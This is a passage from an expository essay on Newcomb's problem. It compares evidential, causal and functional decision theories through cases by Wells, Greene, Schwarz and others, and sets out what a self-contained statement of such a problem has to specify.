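The second step relies on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in debates about free will. Suppose Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and will take control of Jones's brain at the first sign that he might vote for McCain. Jones votes for Obama on his own, so Black never intervenes. Many philosophers say that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain. Ahmed thinks that if Black's readiness to intervene removes that opportunity, it also removes the opportunity to press M and miss out on the million.

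A two-boxer could deny that Black removes any opportunity while doing nothing. They could also deny that Jones was able to press M at that moment, because the necessary pattern hadn't occurred. Ahmed accepts that his conclusion is conditional. Like Horgan's argument about what an agent has the power to do, his argument is hardest to reject for people who already think that a reliable predictor can make some outcomes unavailable to an agent.

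### A case in which EDT followers lose money

Wells thinks wealth is sometimes relevant. If people have equal opportunities and some of them consistently end up poorer, their decisions may well be to blame. So he looks for a case where everyone has the same opportunities but EDT followers do worse.

In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The person has to take the box but can choose whether to pay $3,000 for it. Omega predicts whether they will pay and then sets a light.

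| In the box | Omega predicted | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Taking it for free | On |
| Cheque | Paying | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill | Taking it for free | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill | Paying | Off |

Suppose Omega is always right and the person sees that the light is on. EDT then recommends paying for the box, even though taking it for free seems obviously better because paying doesn't change what is inside. Anyone who pays certainly has the cheque, because the light would be off if they had the bill, so they gain $3,000. People who take the box for free have the cheque only two-thirds of the time and gain about $2,667 on average.

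If the light is off, people who pay lose about $3,667 on average and people who take the box for free lose $4,000, so EDT again recommends paying. Before looking at the light, an EDT follower would still rather take the box for free, but can foresee that they will pay if they look. Wells lets them pay $2,000 to avoid looking, and they accept. They then take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average, including the $2,000. CDT followers look at the light, take the box for free anyway and gain $1,000 on average.

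The coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that EDT followers are poor because of their decisions. EDT followers would do just as well as CDT followers if they could bind themselves to take the box for free after seeing the light. Wells answers that CDT followers make money even though they can't bind themselves either.

Ahmed defended EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, arguing that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which EDT followers really do worse. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example, and EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, presents another case with a series of choices where EDT predictably does worse. Weatherson doesn't think such results show much, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which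 one does better on average than the other.

### Greene's experiments and Schwarz's objections

Greene agrees that one-boxers' wealth doesn't vindicate EDT. If both boxes are transparent, EDT followers take both and usually end up with $1,000, just like CDT followers. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing even in this case will usually see the million and take it. Greene defends "success-first" theories, which are meant to help agents do well in both the original and transparent versions.

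He compares decision theory to medical research. A researcher testing a drug changes the treatment, holds fixed everything the treatment doesn't affect, and measures the results. Decision theorists can do something similar in thought experiments, assuming that people have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. But the theorists first have to choose what to vary.

An experiment that varies the act keeps the prediction fixed, so two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. An experiment that varies the agent's decision theory can change the prediction as well, and theories that recommend one-boxing do better. Greene thinks this difference explains the dispute without assuming that the two sides calculate expected payoffs differently. In the smoking lesion, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

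Greene prefers to vary the theory because he finds it odd that being rational should hold people back once we remove differences in luck, ability and knowledge. He excludes problems whose rewards refer to the theory itself, much as writers on FDT exclude unfair problems. If someone poisoned every patient who received a flu treatment, patients on a placebo would do better, but that wouldn't show the treatment didn't work.

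The objections in Schwarz's blog post on the argument from riches also apply to Greene, though the post doesn't mention him. Schwarz argues that we can compare people's results only if they faced the same choice. He imagines hosting a dinner where CDT's supporters choose from a five-star menu and EDT's supporters choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better meals don't show that CDT is correct. Similarly, people who fly first class are richer than people in economy, but buying a first-class ticket won't make anyone rich.

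Greene's rule excludes the dinner, because the host goes by people's theories. It doesn't answer Schwarz's main point, that people disagree about what counts as the same choice. Schwarz thinks two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. On that comparison, two-boxers always do better. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, which favours one-boxing when the box is opaque. FDT's supporters say that even someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box face the same problem.

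Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a bet that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before people bet, a perfect predictor tells them whether their bet will win. Whatever they hear, EDT recommends the Red Sox, since that bet wins more and loses less. CDT recommends the Yankees. On average, EDT followers lose 70 cents per bet and CDT followers gain 70 cents.

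Ahmed can reply that these averages mix people who heard different predictions. But Schwarz sees no neutral reason to group people by what they know, and admits he has none for his own method either. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question. This is also a problem for Greene, who treats the contents of the boxes as a result of people's decision theory and so deliberately gives them different boxes in the experiment.

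Greene also has trouble turning the experiment into advice for someone facing the boxes. He considers three earlier proposals:

- David Gauthier's proposal is to carry out whatever plan it would have been best to adopt earlier. A one-boxing plan is best before Omega makes its prediction but not afterwards, and Gauthier doesn't specify which time to use.
- Edward McClennen's proposal is to keep resolutions one has actually made. This helps only people who knew about the prediction in advance.
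- Christopher Meacham's proposal is to follow the strategy one would have chosen from one's initial beliefs, before having any evidence. If the agent considers what its strategy would cause, it has to estimate how likely it is that Omega hasn't made its prediction yet. Greene doubts that anyone could make that estimate without evidence.

Greene thinks FDT might avoid these problems because it doesn't depend on causation or timing. But his own experiment depends on causation. If Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced the prediction. Comparing rich and poor agents would then test whatever produced them, which Greene calls an "agent generator", and not how rationally they decide. So for Greene, the one-boxers' wealth counts in their favour only if Omega made its prediction late enough for their decision theory to affect it.

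## What a problem must state to be self-contained

Most tellings of Newcomb's problem omit when Omega made its prediction, among other details. Sjölander notes that the exact wording varies between authors. Some of these omissions matter because a small addition, such as letting people toss a coin, can change which policy earns the most.

Decision theorists have no standard definition of a self-contained problem. We can build a working definition from lists some of them have made of what their own models need. In the comments on cousin_it's post about game trees, lackofcheese listed everything in a tree that affects the answer: the nodes, the branches, the information sets, which branches count as the same move, the chance probabilities and the payoffs. Names such as "Omega" make no difference. Neal gives thirteen conditions for Newcomb's problem, including several about what the person believes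 and wants.

Putting these together, a self-contained description fixes:

- what the agent can do at each point
- what the agent knows at that point
- how the predictor responds to every policy the agent is allowed to follow
- what every combination of act and prediction pays
- which runs of the agent count, if the predictor works by running copies

The best policy also mustn't depend on situations outside the description.

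A self-contained problem can still be unfair, since a reward for following a particular theory can leave no doubt about who gets what.

### What the person knows and wants

The usual story offers two options, although a suspicious person might prefer to take neither box. Taking neither never pays more than the other options, so leaving it out does little harm, but gaps in what the person knows are more serious.

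Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra predicts the choices of game-show contestants and is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she can work out that Cassandra expects philosophy students to take both and has left the opaque box empty. Even a follower of evidential decision theory would then take both boxes.

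Suppose instead that the contestant has just started her course and doesn't know what her classmates think. She may still doubt that Cassandra's record applies to her if she used to be a military intelligence officer, since few philosophy students have that background. Neal therefore requires that nothing the person knows changes how likely they think the prediction is to be correct, given their act.

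The payoffs must also reflect what the person wants. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of the people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, one-boxing averages 230 points and two-boxing averages 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of the participants took one box.

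The program didn't exist, and Neal puts the stakes at around a dollar. With so little to gain, people may have cared about something other than the points, such as not looking greedy. If so, the points weren't their real payoffs, and their choices are weak evidence of whether they reason as EDT recommends.

### Rules for people who toss coins

The story makes clear how Omega treats someone who is certain to one-box or certain to two-box, but not someone who tosses a coin. Under Nozick's rule, the box stays empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal finds this as odd as leaving it empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

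Nozick's rule also requires a definition of choosing at random. Someone could decide to one-box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They wouldn't know the result until they did the sum, but Omega could easily work it out. Joyce (2009) points out in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that people can often go back on a decision to follow a randomizing device.

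The forum post *How to formalize predictors* lists three things a predictor might learn about Bob, who tosses a fair coin:

1. Bob has even odds of one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. Bob will make a particular choice, which the predictor draws at random with the same odds as Bob's own.
3. Bob will make a particular choice, which is certain to be the one he actually makes.

If Omega learns only the odds that someone will one-box, we still need to know how it uses them. Suppose it fills the box for anyone at least as likely to one-box as to two-box. Flipping a fair coin to decide then pays more on average than certain one-boxing, because the box is always full and the person also gets the visible $1,000 half the time.

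The post gives a stranger example, in which Omega fills the box unless the person is certain to two-box. Someone who one-boxes with probability p, where p is above zero, then has an average payoff of

$1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The payoff is $1,000,900 when p is 10% and $1,000,990 when p is 1%. Reducing p always raises the payoff until p reaches zero, when the payoff falls to $1,000, so no policy is best.

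| Omega's rule | Average for a fair coin | Policy with the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box empty for anyone who randomizes | $500 | Always one-box |
| Fill it if one-boxing is at least as likely as two-boxing | $1,000,500 | Toss a fair coin |
| Fill it unless two-boxing is certain | $1,000,500 | None |
| Draw a choice with the person's odds | $500,500 | Always one-box |
| Foresee how the coin lands | $500,500 | Always one-box |

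*How to formalize predictors* favours having Omega predict a randomized choice by making a separate draw with the same probabilities Bob uses. The draw can then be modelled as an extra node in Bob's information set, as in the single-player tree. To foresee the result of Bob's coin flip instead, Omega would have to predict every source of randomness he might use, as well as his reasoning.

One commenter would accept problems with no best policy, as long as a decision theory ranks the available policies correctly. Another thought the answer depends on Omega's powers. A mind reader knows only the odds before the toss, while a predictor that can calculate the coin's flight knows the result, unless the coin uses quantum randomness. Any of these rules can make the problem self-contained, as long as the description includes it.

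People who randomize can also sometimes infer the prediction. Neal imagines that half of all people one-box with probability 80% and the other half with probability 20%. A predictor that tells the groups apart and predicts each person's more likely choice is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But someone who has settled on one-boxing with probability 80% can infer that the box is full, so the predictor's 80% accuracy no longer describes what they know about its contents.

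### Transparent boxes

When both boxes are transparent, people can base their choice on what they see, which allows four policies even without randomizing. The table shows what each policy pays if Omega is never wrong, under two rules for filling the second box.

| Policy | Omega fills it if the person will one-box | Omega fills it if the person would one-box on seeing the million |
|---|---|---|
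| One-box whatever they see | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever they see | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box if it is full, two-box if it is empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box if it is full, one-box if it is empty | No correct prediction is possible | $0 |

The last two policies cause trouble under the rule that refers to what the person *will* do. If someone one-boxes only when the box is full, either prediction will come true, so the description doesn't fix how much they get. If someone one-boxes only when it is empty, any prediction Omega makes will be wrong.

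MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, discuss two repairs. The first bans policies that falsify the prediction. The second, which they prefer, has Omega predict what the person would do on seeing a full box, so each of the four policies has a definite payoff.

MacDermott and colleagues' general principle is that a prediction should depend on the agent's decision *rule*, not its decision. Here the prediction affects what the agent sees, and so what it decides. If the decision also determined the prediction, the arrows in the causal graph would form a loop. The decision rule is in place before the agent sees anything, so it can influence both the prediction and the decision without creating a loop.

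This repair doesn't settle what to do in front of the boxes. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. Someone who one-boxes on seeing the million and otherwise takes both boxes gets $990,010 on average, while someone who always takes both gets $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues explain that followers of CDT and EDT both two-box when the boxes are transparent, but would bind themselves to one-box on seeing the million if they could.

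A problem must also state what the predictor does when it can't reach a prediction. In the problem "agent simulates predictor", Omega may search for a proof of what the agent will do. lackofcheese asked what happens if Omega doesn't find one, and cousin_it guessed that Omega should leave the opaque box empty.

### Which runs of the agent count

If Omega predicts by simulating people, the simulated person hears the same story as the real one. The forum post *Omega lies* points out that part of this story is false for the simulated person, who hears that Omega has already made its decision while Omega is still running the simulation to find out what to decide.

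A self-contained description must specify whether the simulated person counts as an agent facing the problem. If so, the description can't say that every agent knows Omega has already filled the boxes, and it must also give the simulated agent's payoffs. If only the real person counts, they face a single decision after Omega has filled the boxes.

The same question comes up whenever another program in the scenario has the agent's source code. In simple versions of UDT, the problem statement lists the places where the agent's decision occurs. Finding those places in a raw description of the world is much harder, and forum writers working on UDT treated it as a separate, unsolved problem.

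### Levi's charge that the problem is underspecified

Even Omega's accuracy can be ambiguous. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published 1975), Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that Omega's predictions are nearly always right overall, and argued that this leaves the solution indeterminate.

An Omega that makes the same prediction for everyone is nearly always right if nearly everyone makes the same choice, and EDT then recommends two-boxing. Omega's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine what EDT recommends. Neal answers that it is natural to require equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, because the problem is about Omega's skill, not how many people take one box. That extra condition resolves the ambiguity, but many versions of the problem leave it out.

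In *Decision*, Jeffrey says the problem seems ill posed because it gives too much information about how acts and predictions are related. However, the usual story omits some of the probabilities his argument needs.

Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, go further than Levi and argue that the circumstances supposedly defining the problem generate a regress. In their view, the regress prevents anyone from setting up the problem, so adding an accuracy for each group wouldn't help. But the earlier model in which Omega reads imperfect dispositions has consistent probabilities for every act and prediction, so at least one precise version of the story exists, whether or not it captures everything people mean by Newcomb's problem.

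### Writing the problem as a program

Some forum writers think Newcomb's problem is really a short computer program, and that the boxes and Omega only guide our intuitions. They compare complaints about how Omega could exist to complaints about frictionless pulleys in physics exercises.

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) contains a program of this kind. For a candidate act x, it works as follows:

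1. Generate an act and a prediction.
2. Discard the run unless the act and the prediction match.
3. Discard the run unless the act is x.
4. Return the payoff.

The program recommends one-boxing. Discarding the mismatches removes the two cells that the payout rule also leaves out, so with the usual sums the program compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. EDT evaluates an act x by keeping only the runs in which the agent happens to do x.

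A follower of CDT would instead write a program that generates the prediction first and then sets the act to x, without discarding any runs. Two-boxing would then earn $1,000 more. A follower of FDT might write the agent as a function that the program calls twice, once to make the prediction and once to choose the boxes. Changing the function would change both, so one-boxing would earn more.

All three programs are complete, but people who disagree about Newcomb's problem will disagree about which one represents it. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about the standard procedure of updating beliefs and then maximizing expected utility. When EDT and CDT diverge, one has to choose between them before that procedure has a well-defined problem to solve.

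Agents that follow different decision theories also need different facts. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents choose. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns acts at random in a way that Omega can't foresee. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output everywhere, and nobody can yet say how it could find that out, even in principle. A problem description for an FDT agent therefore has to supply this information.

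### Must the states be independent of the acts?

In Leonard Savage's 1950s version of decision theory, each possible state of the world has a single probability, whatever the agent does. As Schmidtz and Wright describe it, Jeffrey relaxed this by adding a second table that gives the probability of each state under each act.

According to Joyce, requiring that states be independent of acts can mean either that acts don't *cause* the states or that acts aren't *evidence* about them. Joyce notes that the choice often doesn't matter, because acts are usually evidence only about outcomes they help to cause or prevent.

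In Newcomb's problem, the choice of payoff table matters because a table with columns for what Omega predicted gives a different answer from one with columns for whether Omega is right.

| States | Does the act affect the state? | Is the act evidence about the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted one-boxing, or it predicted two-boxing | No | Yes |
| Omega is right, or it is wrong | Yes | No, if it is equally accurate about both acts |

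If Omega predicted one-boxing, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong, so the act affects whether Omega is right. But if Omega is 90% accurate about each act, learning what someone did leaves the probability that Omega was right about them at 90%.

Each table therefore passes only one of the tests. Requiring causal independence gives us the table in which two-boxing is dominant, while requiring evidential independence gives us the one in which one-boxing has the higher average. So asking for independent states doesn't resolve the dispute unless we first decide which kind of independence matters.

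### Omega and Upsilon

A problem description can include everything so far and still not determine the best policy. The forum writer cousin_it, for example, imagined a second god, Upsilon, who offers a similar pair of boxes. Upsilon puts $2,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents who would one-box for Upsilon and two-box for Omega.

If both gods predict perfectly, the payoffs are as follows.

| Policy | If the agent meets Omega | If the agent meets Upsilon |
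|---|---|---|
| One-box for both | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One-box for Omega, two-box for Upsilon | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box for Omega, one-box for Upsilon | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two-box for both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

No policy wins both large prizes. Let o be the probability of meeting Omega and u the probability of meeting Upsilon. For an agent that always one-boxes for Upsilon, being disposed to two-box for Omega is better if

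u × $2,000,000 is greater than o × $999,000,

which means u/o must be above 0.4995. An agent that one-boxes for Omega can do slightly better by taking both of Upsilon's boxes, since the opaque one will be empty anyway. That raises the threshold to 999/1,999, or about 0.4997. So if Upsilon is at least half as likely to appear as Omega, it is better to be disposed to two-box for Omega.

The usual story doesn't specify how likely Upsilon is. Someone facing the choice has already met Omega, and if they will never meet Upsilon, its rule can't affect what they receive. A follower of EDT can then one-box, and a follower of CDT can two-box, without estimating u. But if they might meet Upsilon later, a follower of EDT has to do the calculation above, using the probability of that meeting.

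A UDT agent can't dismiss Upsilon so easily, because it judges its whole policy from the start. Even if Omega proves that Upsilon doesn't exist, the agent still counts the money it would have received had it met Upsilon instead. It can ignore Upsilon only if that meeting was impossible or very unlikely from the start.

Another reply is that there might also be a mirror god, who puts $2,000,000 in the box for agents who would one-box both for it and for Omega. If v is the probability of meeting this god, the advantage of one-boxing for Omega is

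o × $999,000 − (u − v) × $1,999,000.

When u equals v, the other two gods cancel out, and one-boxing for Omega is better. Like the pairing of Newcomb's Revenge with Newcomb's Apology, this depends on the two being equally likely. cousin_it and another forum member argued by email about whether such beings must cancel out, but neither persuaded the other.

Rewards for dispositions don't always leave the best policy open. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Being disposed to pay is worth

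0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

on average, and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. The reward depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, but the description includes that situation and its probability. What the Upsilon case lacks is the ratio of u to o.

We can always imagine another being, such as Upsilon, that offers a bigger reward for the opposite disposition. A self-contained problem must therefore either include such beings, with their probabilities, or exclude them. Ordinary problems about acts need a similar exclusion, since a friend might have promised $5,000 to anyone who two-boxes. But the friend would pay because of what the agent actually does, so we can add the $5,000 to that act's payoff. We may not be able to do the same with Upsilon's reward, because the agent might never meet Upsilon.

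Upsilon does not affect the original problem if we accept Neal's condition that only the money from a single episode matters. The hypothetical version of the payout rule is more vulnerable. Nobody chooses any boxes, so only the disposition can be evaluated, and its value depends on every being that might reward or punish it.

The table below applies the conditions to four cases. The payout rule appears in its hypothetical version, and in the transparent case Omega predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

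| Condition | Original problem | Payout rule | Transparent boxes | Omega and Upsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | One box or both | None | One box or both, after seeing the contents | One box or both, from whichever god appears |
| Knowledge | Everything except the prediction | Not needed, since nobody chooses | Everything, including the contents | Which god is present, but not its prediction |
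| Response to every policy | Needs a rule for coins, such as Nozick's, and an accuracy for each act | Needs a rule for coins and an accuracy for each disposition | Covers all four policies, but needs a rule for coins | Covers all four policies, but needs a rule for coins |
| Payoffs | Four sums | Two sums | Four sums | Four sums for each god |
| Runs that count | Unclear if Omega uses a simulation | Unclear if Omega uses a simulation | Unclear, and a simulated agent may see a million that isn't there | Unclear, and Upsilon may simulate a meeting with Omega |
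| No dependence on outside situations | Holds if only this episode matters | Holds only if no other being rewards or punishes the disposition | Holds if only this episode matters | Fails unless the description gives the ratio of u to o |
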